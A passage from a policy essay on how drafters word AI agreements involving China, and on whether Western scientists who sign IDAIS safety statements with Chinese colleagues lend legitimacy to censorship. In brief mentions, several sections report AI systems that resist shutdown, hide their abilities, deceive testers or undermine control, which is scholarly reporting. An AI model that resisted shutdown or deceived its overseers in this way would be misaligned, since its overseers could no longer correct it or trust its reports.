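Drafters can also define "safety" in the text, and the American-led UN resolution of March 2024 does something like this. It defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as non-military systems that are human-centric, reliable, explainable and fully respectful of human rights, among other qualities. A chatbot trained to refuse questions about June 4 doesn't fit that description well. China co-sponsored the resolution anyway, so Beijing will evidently accept some definitions it might find awkward.

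The weakness of defining a phrase is that other documents can reuse it without the definition. China's own resolution that July reused "safe, secure and trustworthy", as the text in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* shows. But the Americans had defined the phrase only for their own resolution, so reusing it doesn't automatically adopt their definition. Definitions are also slow to negotiate, since delegates can dispute every adjective and translators have to get each one right in Chinese.

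### Citing human rights treaties

When drafters cite existing human rights law, the choice of treaty matters because China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but never ratified it. That covenant contains the best-known guarantee of free expression. If a declaration asks governments to respect "their obligations" under human rights treaties, Beijing can agree without accepting that guarantee.

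A careful drafter would cite treaties that do bind China. It ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1992, which gives children the freedom to seek and receive "information and ideas of all kinds". It joined the UN convention against racial discrimination in 1981, which requires that people of every ethnic origin enjoy free expression equally. Neither would settle the matter. The children's convention allows restrictions for national security and public order, and Beijing could reply to the racial discrimination convention that it restricts everyone equally. But a Chinese diplomat could not dismiss either treaty as one that China hasn't joined.

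Negotiators often settle for citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which isn't a treaty. In the American-drafted UN General Assembly resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, states "reaffirm" international law but use the weaker verb "recall" for the Universal Declaration. China's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), opens with the same words. Reusing agreed language can therefore help democracies as well as Beijing, though here it preserved a fairly mild reference to the Declaration.

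Negotiating for rights language can also use up bargaining power. The EU described such a trade at the UN in 2026, in its *EU Explanation of Vote* (EEAS) on a political declaration about HIV. European negotiators had kept caveats off the human rights commitments, but they thought the rights-based approach as a whole had been weakened so much that they called the result unacceptable. Negotiators on an AI text could similarly protect one sentence on rights but have to give up the paragraphs around it.

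### Removing slogans and adding a disclaimer

A government can refuse any reference to one state's program. Drafters would then replace a mention of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative with "international efforts on AI governance", or delete it. This is easy if the phrase is new. Once it counts as agreed language, removing it can mean losing much of the surrounding text, as happened in the Security Council with the Belt and Road in 2019.

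The rule is easier to defend if it applies to everyone. Trump ordered US agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of September 29. An American delegate who objects to Xi's vocabulary will have trouble insisting on Trump's term.

A more explicit option is a clause stating that nothing in the text endorses any participant's domestic rules. Treaty lawyers have long used similar clauses to let governments cooperate despite a dispute. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for instance, let countries with rival territorial claims run the continent together without giving up their own claims or recognizing anyone else's. The closest precedent with China is the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the American and Chinese governments recorded "essential differences" between their social systems before listing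 what they agreed on.

None of the main AI texts with China seems to contain a disclaimer about domestic AI rules. Hosts probably dislike such disclaimers because they draw attention to the disagreement that a summit is supposed to play down. A disclaimer saying that signatories take no position on one another's rules could also help China, which could cite it the next time a Western signatory criticizes its censorship.

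### Putting objections on record

An explanation of position is a short statement that a delegate reads before or after the vote and the UN prints in the record of the meeting. Other governments can't block it, so it takes little negotiation, but it doesn't change the adopted text.

Governments often use explanations of vote to qualify their support. At the 2025 session of the First Committee, the United States joined consensus on a cybersecurity resolution but insisted in its *Explanation of vote* that the new body it concerned must not add "exorbitant costs" to the UN budget. The EU was more detailed in an *EU Explanation of Vote* on a global health resolution, where it went through the text by paragraph number and objected that one paragraph was inconsistent with language agreed in 2018.

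American diplomats have used such statements against Chinese slogans for years. When the United States cast the only vote against China's human rights resolution in March 2018, its delegate complained that China wanted to insert its head of state's thoughts into human rights vocabulary. Americans objected to "win-win cooperation" on similar grounds in the Assembly's economic committee. In 2021, the United States, France and Britain jointly protested the phrase "shared future". The First Committee still used it, but the protest put on record that the three governments did not accept it.

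A joint explanation also has to satisfy every government in the group. In September 2025, the Assembly adopted a resolution on cooperation between the UN and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. Denmark explained the vote for 26 EU members, all except Hungary (EEAS, *EU Explanation of Vote*, 2025).

On China's AI resolution of July 2024, Western governments relied much more on the text itself. The UN General Assembly's copy of the draft China tabled lists co-sponsors such as Cuba, Iran, Pakistan and Venezuela, but neither the United States nor any EU member. The final list in the General Assembly's catalogue includes the United States, the UK, Spain and Sweden. These four governments went further than joining consensus, because a co-sponsor vouches for the whole text.

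Washington and London had some reason to be satisfied with the China-led UN resolution. Member states had been through four rounds of consultations, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). The draft recalled the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and reaffirmed the American resolution from March. The American Society of International Law summarized the result as emphasizing ethics and human rights. Because Washington and London had co-sponsored the resolution, they had little room to enter a reservation.

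Bloomberg (2024) reported the co-sponsorship while calling the resolution "largely symbolic", and Razdan, writing in the South China Morning Post, listed the United States among more than 140 co-sponsors of what she called a diplomatic win for Beijing. Few newspaper readers will look up the verbatim record of the Assembly's 97th plenary meeting, catalogued as *General Assembly official records, 78th session* (2024), which they would need to find out whether a government added a caveat.

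In March, supporters of the American resolution published their own reading of the text before the Assembly adopted it, in EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems*. A statement on a foreign ministry's website, timed for the day of the vote, is more likely to reach journalists than a speech in the meeting record.

Dissociation is stronger because the government rejects a named paragraph instead of explaining how it interprets one. China has done this itself. When the G20 finance ministers met in India in February 2023, Russia and China would not accept two paragraphs about the war in Ukraine, and a footnote recorded their refusal. A footnote stays attached to the document, so it is much harder to miss than a separate speech. The danger is retaliation. If France dissociates from a clause on respect for national laws, China can dissociate from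 the one on human rights, which leaves a campaigner in Hanoi or Nairobi with a weaker text to quote.

### Avoiding a common text

The Indian document of 2023 was a chair's summary, in which the host reports the discussion on its own authority and nobody else has to endorse it. Alongside the Bletchley declaration, Britain also published chairs' summaries of the first day's discussions and a chair's statement on safety testing from the second day. Papua New Guinea issued a chair's statement in 2018 after APEC's leaders failed to agree.

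A summary limits what a government endorses, but nobody can hold China to a promise that appears only in a summary Britain wrote. A summary is also a poor choice when China is the host, since Beijing would write it. The host had influence in Shenzhen even though the text needed consensus. Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, reports that the title "Outlook" came from a Chinese proposal.

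Governments can also leave the work to officials or technical bodies, which avoids a photograph of two leaders shaking hands. A British director and a Chinese director-general chaired the two countries' AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). Few people outside the two governments will have heard of it. But officials of that rank can't promise much, and technical talks can still include censors, as these did when the Cyberspace Administration joined the Chinese delegation.

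Parallel statements let each government include its own complaints. After American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the talks "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese account, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), says China puts people first and wants AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair". No joint text would have contained the American complaint, but the two separate accounts gave outsiders little idea of what, if anything, the governments had agreed.

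### Two names for one dialogue

The September 2026 understandings were much closer to a common text, with clearly coordinated wording. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet at length, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list in full.

| Point | White House | Chinese government | Difference |
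|---|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | Name of the technology and order of the countries |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" | One term |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | The American version allows an earlier date |
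| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | One term |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | Not in the list | Only one government reports an agreement |
| The wider relationship | "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" | "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" | None |

The separate wording let Beijing avoid Trump's term and Washington avoid the old one. Mint reports that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the new name, though its foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

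The terms both governments left out matter more for legitimization. Neither sentence contains "safety" or "security" (both *anquan* in Chinese), or mentions sovereignty or respect for national laws. Neither mentions governance, although China's spokesman talked about improving it when Beijing confirmed the plan in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). That omission suited Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes his warning that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

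The two names might suggest different subjects, since researchers normally use "superintelligence" for future systems far more capable than people. But the mismatch is probably harmless, because the US government now applies its term to all AI.

The word "incident" is a bigger problem because neither government defined it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it isn't clear what each would have to tell the other. The United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. An American official would think of an AI agent breaking into a power company, but a Chinese official could also think of a foreign chatbot that spreads accounts of the Tiananmen crackdown, because China counts political security as part of national security. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports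 that Xi spoke at the summit of guarding against the "misuse or malicious use" of AI, a phrase that could cover either event. If Beijing used the channel to complain about a chatbot's answers, Washington could refuse to discuss the complaint but could not cite any text that rules it out.

The governments used identical words about the wider relationship, and one of them, "respect", gave Beijing more to quote than anything in the AI paragraph, which negotiators had kept bare. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) from the May summit had based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the Americans had put "respect" first. Foreign Minister Wang Yi promptly explained that respect covers each country's choice of social system and its core interests, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an item in the Los Angeles Times' China Watch, a supplement of Chinese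 state media content. Chinese officials count one-party rule as part of their social system.

News organizations didn't always preserve the difference between the two statements. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* gave Indian readers both versions. KBC's *China, US forge eight-point consensus after Xi-Trump talks* used Beijing's list and its term, "AI dialogue", and presented the result as a consensus. A Kenyan official who relied on KBC, the national broadcaster, would have had no reason to suspect that there were two statements.

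### Redrafting one clause

Suppose that a summit host circulates this invented but fairly typical sentence:

> Participants will strengthen AI security, with full respect for each country's national laws.

A Chinese regulator could cite both the reference to security and the reference to national laws to defend the refusal tests. The Chinese word for "security," *anquan*, can include political security, and China's laws ban undermining national unity.

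**Step 1: name the dangers.**

> Participants will reduce the risks of advanced AI, including loss of human control and help with mass-casualty weapons, with full respect for each country's national laws.

China would probably accept both examples, since Xi has called for human control of AI. It would probably refuse to drop the word *anquan* from the Chinese version, because that word links the declaration to China's own standards and to a Party priority. It might also ask for Xi's phrase "misuse or malicious use". The word "including" is a bigger weakness, because it lets a government add any danger it wants to the list later, such as threats to "ideological safety".

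**Step 2: close the list.**

> Participants will reduce two risks of advanced AI: loss of human control over an AI system, and its use to develop or deliver biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. They will do so with full respect for each country's national laws.

The phrase "over an AI system" is included for the Chinese translation, because *shikong*, the Chinese for "out of control", also commonly describes public opinion that officials fail to contain.

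China would probably refuse a closed list unless it got something in return. A text that covers only dangers supports the American case for export controls, because governments usually restrict technology that can help people build weapons. China would therefore want a sentence on equal access to AI. European governments could probably accept that sentence, since it has little to do with censorship, but the United States might not.

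**Step 3: replace the reference to national laws.**

> Participants will reduce two risks of advanced AI: loss of human control over an AI system, and its use to develop or deliver biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. This text does not address or endorse any participant's other rules on AI.

I expect the hardest argument to be over the words "does not address or endorse". Respect for national laws is close to the sovereignty principle in Xi's own AI initiative, and "endorse" suggests that China has rules nobody would want to endorse. A sensible fallback is to drop "or endorse". "Does not address" still prevents an honest reader from treating the text as approval, and China might even like it because it also prevents anyone from using the text to criticize Chinese rules. The Americans might want reassurance too, because Kratsios strongly objects to global governance. A word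 such as "voluntary" would reassure them without mentioning anyone's laws.

The final version contains nothing on human rights, so a Vietnamese blogger could not cite it to challenge a keyword filter. That omission seems acceptable in a text about weapons and loss of control, where few readers would expect a promise of free expression. It would be much worse in a long declaration on AI and society.

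### How far the devices work

Careful wording doesn't prevent selective use of a text. China's 2024 resolution was about helping poorer countries, but a day after its adoption, Global Times' *UN adopts Chinese resolution on closing AI gap* (2024) paired the news with a call for Washington to drop its limits on AI investment in China. The resolution's clause on a non-discriminatory business environment made it easy to connect the two. An explanation of position stating that security restrictions are unaffected would not prevent such claims, but it would give American officials an answer to them.

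Rights language has the opposite problem, because governments can accept it and then ignore it. China co-sponsored a call to stop using AI that violates human rights, but it kept its surveillance systems. Stricter wording might have meant no agreement, as with the military AI blueprint that China declined to endorse in Seoul. Whether an ignored commitment is worse than no agreement depends partly on whether anyone outside China will use the rights language.

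Expert advice on these choices is mostly about making talks productive. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), a Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander recommend a modest exchange of technical practices without a negotiated text. They would limit it to shared risks such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and exclude export controls and open-source policy. They also want both delegations to include senior officials and technical experts, and partly blame the stalled Geneva talks on who attended. This format would leave Beijing very little to quote, but they favor it for other reasons.

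China's threat to block a UN mission's mandate over a slogan shows that negotiators believe wording matters. It doesn't show that a disclaimer changes what a Kenyan official or an Indonesian voter concludes from a list of signatories, and nobody seems to have tested that. Researchers could do so fairly easily with a survey experiment. Half the respondents would see a declaration and its signatories, and the other half would see the same text with an added sentence saying that it does not endorse any participant's domestic rules. If both groups liked China's chatbot rules equally, diplomats would have a good reason to stop negotiating over disclaimers.

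## Do scientists who sign with Chinese colleagues incur the same cost?

Chinese and Western scientists have been signing joint texts on AI since before the Bletchley summit. The best known come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings whose participants publish a statement each time. These signatures don't bind any country, and the statements are mostly about dangers such as engineered pathogens. But many of the Chinese signatories work for state institutions, and some of the recommended safeguards use the same techniques as Chinese censorship.

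### Who organizes the dialogues

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. They were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by Russell's research center at Berkeley, CHAI, lists the partners as the center, the nonprofit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation.

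The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, has since organized meetings with other partners. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, as the partner in Venice, and two Chinese research bodies, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as the partners in Shanghai. In April 2026, IDAIS met in London with an Oxford University institute.

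Private foundations pay for most unofficial US-China research on AI governance, according to Yaqi Li's 2026 China Focus prize essay, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Li names Berggruen, the Minderoo Foundation and Open Philanthropy among the donors. Li is describing the field in general, so the essay doesn't establish who paid for each of these meetings.

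### What the five statements ask for

| Meeting | Main demands | Wording on values, control or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, shutdown of systems that cross red lines | AI must fit "appropriate norms and values" |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines, with market access tied to an international audit | Governments need "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" |
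| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, research on verification | Automated monitoring of how models behave after release |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety tests, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start | Monitoring of models before and after release |
| London, April 2026 | Testing and delayed release of models with dangerous cyber abilities, screening of DNA orders | Identity checks and "misuse monitoring", with privacy safeguards |

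A red line is a limit that no AI system may cross, whoever builds it. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, sets five. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses. Nor should a system consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of those four lines.

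The Beijing signatories also proposed a way to enforce these limits. Governments would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or ability, and national regulators would adopt matching rules. International auditors would check each country's rules, and a country that failed would lose access to global markets.

The next statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), would require developers to make a "safety case" for any model that passed an early-warning threshold. A safety case is a quantitative argument strong enough to convince scientists that the design is safe. The Venice signatories also wanted research into verification, so that one government could check another's claims without seeing its secrets. They suggested independent audits, tamper-evident records of what software did, and monitoring features built into AI chips.

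By July 2025 the scientists were more worried about what existing systems had already done. They warned in the Shanghai statement that some systems could undermine their creators' efforts to control them and tended to do so.

The Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London statements do not endorse censorship or the surveillance of minorities. They don't mention human rights either, although Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed the Venice statement. That omission seems fairly harmless in texts limited to catastrophic risks.

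### Familiar tools, different targets

The London statement's proposals most resemble the methods of Chinese content control. To prevent biological misuse, its signatories want developers to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data, train models to refuse certain requests, verify users' identities and monitor how they use the most capable systems. Chinese developers already filter training data and train models to refuse questions, and Chinese law requires many online services to verify users' identities.

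Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the statement in English and in a Chinese translation labeled official. The Chinese term for refusal training contains *juda*, "refusing to answer", the word TC260 uses in its refusal tests. A Chinese official could therefore truthfully claim that Bengio and Russell support *juda* for dangerous content.

But the official would have to leave out what the refusal training targets. The signatories limit it to "high-consequence biological misuse", and they want companies to get better at telling legitimate users from malicious ones. For cyber abilities, they ask for safeguards on user privacy throughout. Nothing in the statement supports making a chatbot refuse to discuss June 4, 1989.

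The footnote defining "non-state actors" is more troubling in Chinese than in English. The English version covers individuals, criminal groups and others "with intent and capacity to misuse AI capabilities". The Chinese version covers people who act without government authorization, from motives that include ideology and money. A dissident who writes an essay with a chatbot fits the Chinese definition but not the English one.

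This was probably careless translation. Near the end, the English version has trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, so the translators may have worked from a different draft. The main Chinese text refers to "malicious" non-state actors, so someone would have to quote the footnote alone to use it against a dissident.

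The Ditchley statement has a similar problem. In the English version, the signatories want AI aligned with its designer's intent and with "appropriate norms and values". The Chinese version drops "appropriate" and refers to *shehui guifan yu jiazhiguan*, "social norms and values". It doesn't mention core socialist values, but a Chinese regulator would naturally regard them as an example of such values. The signatories also warned that AI could destabilize "existing institutions", which a Party official could take to include the Party.

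Official Chinese texts are more direct than the scientists' four statements. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) deals with the use of AI "to manipulate public opinion", a worry that many democracies share but that Chinese censors also invoke. None of the four statements contains that phrase.

### The Singapore Consensus

Governments have a larger role in the Singapore Consensus. Singapore's government hosted the conference behind it in April 2025. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, the host's own account, reports more than 100 experts from 11 countries, and Li counts 88 signatories. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research problems, and its readers are mostly people who might work on or fund them.

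The original Singapore Consensus covers how to assess an AI system's risks, build a trustworthy system, and control it once people are using it. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* notes that the consensus deals only with general-purpose AI, such as language models. Contributors to the updated edition, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, include people from Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Huawei and Microsoft.

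A censor would find little to quote in a list of research topics, but some of the research could help with censorship. One topic, "specification and validation", covers defining what a system should do. Engineers then need methods to make the system do that reliably. The same methods could stop a model from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus or help it pass China's political refusal tests. This risk would exist even if no Chinese scientists took part, because researchers publish most such methods openly.

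### What state affiliation means

A state-affiliated scientist is a researcher employed, funded or appointed by a government body or a state-run university or laboratory. Most of the prominent Chinese signatories are state-affiliated. Yao is dean of two Tsinghua institutes, including its College of AI. Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, is a Tsinghua professor. Xue Lan is dean of the university's Schwarzman College, and China's science ministry chose him in 2019 to lead an expert committee on AI governance. Zeng Yi works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has served on a UN advisory body on AI.

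Some of the Chinese signatories are closer to the government than a professor normally is. The list of Shanghai signatories includes two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's industry ministry. It also includes Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, with no post given. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the meeting, had helped launch another AI safety dialogue a year earlier. That dialogue's founding leaflet lists a Shanghai district government and a laboratory of the state broadcaster among the other founders.

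By the definition above, Russell is also state-affiliated, because Berkeley is a public university. Bengio chairs an international scientific report on AI safety that the British government supports. Other Western signatories have ties to AI companies. IDAIS lists Sam Bowman as an employee of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Dan Hendrycks as an adviser to xAI and Scale AI. These people might have their own reasons to prefer some safety rules over others.

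The important difference is how each country treats people who criticize its government. Russell has campaigned for years for a treaty on autonomous weapons that Washington opposes, and he has kept his job. China's Higher Education Law puts the presidents of state universities under the leadership of the university's Communist Party committee. After Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan criticized surveillance, censors deleted her posts. State media also attacked her, according to Wang.

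Chinese scientists can be blunt about the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, quotes Zeng telling the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". But their willingness to discuss extinction is weak evidence that they could safely discuss Xinjiang. It would also be unfair to treat their silence on Xinjiang as agreement with the government, because Lao's case gives any Chinese scientist a good reason to keep quiet.

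Li also writes that Western researchers have to consider whether a Chinese co-author is offering independent analysis or a message from the state. This doubt matters less for technical claims that others can test. If a Tsinghua professor reports that a model copied itself in an experiment, a laboratory in Toronto can repeat the experiment.

### Is an individual's signature cheaper?

The simplest argument that a scientist's signature does less harm than a government's is that Bengio does not represent Canada, so his signature hardly implies that Ottawa approves of Chinese internet law. He can also criticize Chinese censorship the next day without consulting a foreign ministry, whereas a minister may keep quiet to protect a trade deal. And since the subject is technical, the scientists don't have to negotiate phrases about sovereignty or national laws.

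In the Venice statement, the signatories defended working together by asking governments to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". Li, who has held research posts at several Chinese institutions, gives American officials a more self-interested reason to support such meetings. He argues that they should see these contacts as "intelligence, not concession", because the meetings show how Chinese thinking about AI is changing.

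However, Chinese propaganda can still feature scientists who sign as individuals. The foreign praise that Fang found in Chinese-language media came from individual experts, and editors often distorted their words. Praise from a famous professor may even be more useful than praise from a government, because readers expect governments to be diplomatic.

The meetings also take place close to state events. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* places the signing of the Shanghai statement on the sidelines of the 2025 World AI Conference, which Premier Li Qiang opened. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise whose head signed the statement, was the conference's official adviser on AI governance. Two days after the conference ended, China Daily's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025) reported that experts "from home and abroad reached a consensus" on coordinating AI governance. A reader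 who had heard that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, signed something in Shanghai that week could easily assume he had joined this consensus.

Such settings are not unusual. Later in 2025, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge issued a joint statement at a science conference linked to the Belt and Road Initiative, according to AIR Net, the research network they were launching. Both have signed IDAIS statements.

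Chinese institutions also publicize the texts as their own achievements. The participants in London wrote a "consensus statement", but *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), a Tsinghua University news item, calls it a declaration in its headline and names Tsinghua first. This is ordinary university publicity. The article accurately summarizes the warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons and doesn't use them to defend China's chatbot rules.

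After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. These presentations give officials a chance to be seen with famous scientists, but they are also the scientists' most direct way to influence policy. A critic who wants scientists to avoid meeting officials would have them give up much of their reason for going to Beijing and Shanghai.

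The hardest objection to answer concerns the people left out of the scientists' meetings. Wang warned against treating Beijing's priorities as everything that people in China care about. She was writing about government talks, but scientists could make the same mistake. Lao works at the same university as Yao and Zhang, and her subject is closely related to AI governance, but she did not sign any of the first four statements. If the organizers had invited her to discuss surveillance, officials might have refused to cooperate with the meetings, and she might have got into more trouble.

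Chinese participants probably have to avoid the subject of surveillance whether or not anyone makes that a condition of attending. Western participants don't face the same danger, although they might worry about their colleagues' safety or their own access to China. They can raise surveillance outside the meetings, at much less risk to the Chinese scientists than if they raised it inside.

A brief reference to human rights might also be possible. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a separate appeal for an international agreement, includes human rights violations among the risks of AI. Its individual signatories include Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI. Tang had signed the Venice statement, and Tse had signed the Shanghai one.

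The call does not accuse China of anything, which presumably made it easier to sign. It also did not require Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, to change how its chatbot answers questions about Uyghur culture. But it suggests that a future IDAIS statement could mention human rights without losing every Chinese signatory.

### The Pugwash precedent

Scientists faced similar accusations during the Cold War. In 1955 Albert Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and nine others published a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. It led to a 1957 meeting in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where 22 scientists and scholars from both sides of the Iron Curtain discussed nuclear weapons. The meetings continued as the Pugwash Conferences. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, compares the AI dialogues to these conferences.

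Critics had reasons to be suspicious. The Soviet Academy of Sciences chose the Soviet participants, and its chief scientific secretary led the first delegation. Cyrus Eaton, the American industrialist who paid for the first meeting, accepted the Lenin Peace Prize from Moscow in 1960. The next year, the staff of the US Senate's internal security subcommittee published a report portraying the conferences as an outlet for Soviet propaganda. Soviet delegates often repeated their government's positions, and they could not openly criticize it at home.

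The scientists' influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was real but limited. Negotiators had been stuck on how to detect secret underground tests without letting foreign inspectors travel around Soviet territory. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that would record earthquakes and explosions. In December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he would accept a few such stations. The proposal, the scientists' best-known idea, helped the negotiations along, but the two governments could not agree on inspections. The final treaty avoided the problem of detecting underground tests by leaving them legal.

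The evidence is better for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defenses against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders at first thought defensive weapons were obviously good. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, explained that such defenses could make the arms race worse, because if one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through. American and Soviet scientists kept discussing this argument at Pugwash and in a smaller joint study group.

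In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives and interviews to argue that these contacts helped change minds in Moscow. The change was slow. Premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected the American argument when he met President Johnson in 1967, and Soviet leaders didn't agree to talks until the following year. They also had reasons to negotiate because of cost, technical trouble with their own system and fear of an American one. Evangelista's case is persuasive mainly because he traces an unfamiliar idea from particular meetings to people who advised the Soviet leadership.

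Pugwash and its president, Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The prize doesn't show how much they achieved, but the conferences didn't prevent Western scientists from protesting against Soviet repression. In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint seminars with its Soviet counterpart after the Soviet government sent the physicist Andrei Sakharov into internal exile. In 1981 a committee of the US academy began regular arms control talks with Soviet scientists. American scientists could evidently object to Sakharov's treatment and still discuss nuclear weapons with people who worked for the state that was punishing him.

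The comparison with AI has limits. Moscow's main concession was to restrict weapons that only governments owned, whereas companies sell AI to the public. Much of what the IDAIS signatories propose would also give governments more control over those companies, including Chinese ones.

### Influence on China, or coincidence?

No one has yet traced an idea from the AI dialogues into Chinese policy the way Evangelista did for missile defense. The closest evidence is about international contacts more generally. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025 as China's counterpart to Western AI safety institutes. The paper concludes that including senior Chinese figures in foreign forums "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy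 priority" in China.

In this account, foreign recognition made concern about AI's dangers respectable, whereas critics of joint texts expect it to make repression respectable. The account's examples are the Bletchley summit and a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. Scientists signed that statement as individuals, so it is a reasonable guide to the effect the IDAIS statements might have, but not evidence that they had it.

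MIRI lists Yao, Xue and Zeng among the association's leaders, and all three have signed IDAIS statements. This shows that the signatories have access to people who make policy, but not that the dialogues changed anyone's mind. All three were prominent in Chinese AI before the first meeting, and officials may prefer advisers who already agree with them.

Similar wording is even weaker evidence. In September 2026, TC260 published a third version of its AI safety framework, which covers models that improve themselves or deceive the people testing them. Both dangers were in the Beijing statement of March 2024. But the committee also described AI industry reports of models that resisted shutdown or hid their abilities, so it could have learned about the dangers from those. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*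 that the framework is only guidance.

The Ditchley meeting could not have prompted China's requirement that companies register chatbots before launch, because China had adopted it three months earlier. China also had a different reason for requiring registration. Its rule depends on a service's influence over the public, while the Ditchley signatories wanted mandatory registration of powerful models based on what the models can do.

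The International Telecommunication Union claims in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that the Ditchley and Beijing statements "informed" later official negotiations. Negotiators may have adopted the scientists' proposals, or they may only have read the statements. Researchers would need drafts of the official texts, or interviews with the people who wrote them, to tell which.

Chinese officials also seem to have other priorities. Kyle Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that fear of AI as a threat to humanity is not central to Chinese policymaking. He thinks officials worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, social unrest and chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, although he sees limited signs that they are taking large-scale dangers more seriously. If the dialogues had strongly influenced Beijing by 2026, those dangers would probably rank higher.

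At Ditchley and again in Beijing, the scientists asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which was one of their more unusual demands. If that fraction appeared in a Chinese regulation, it would be better evidence, because it would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

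## What have joint texts with China achieved on frontier risk?

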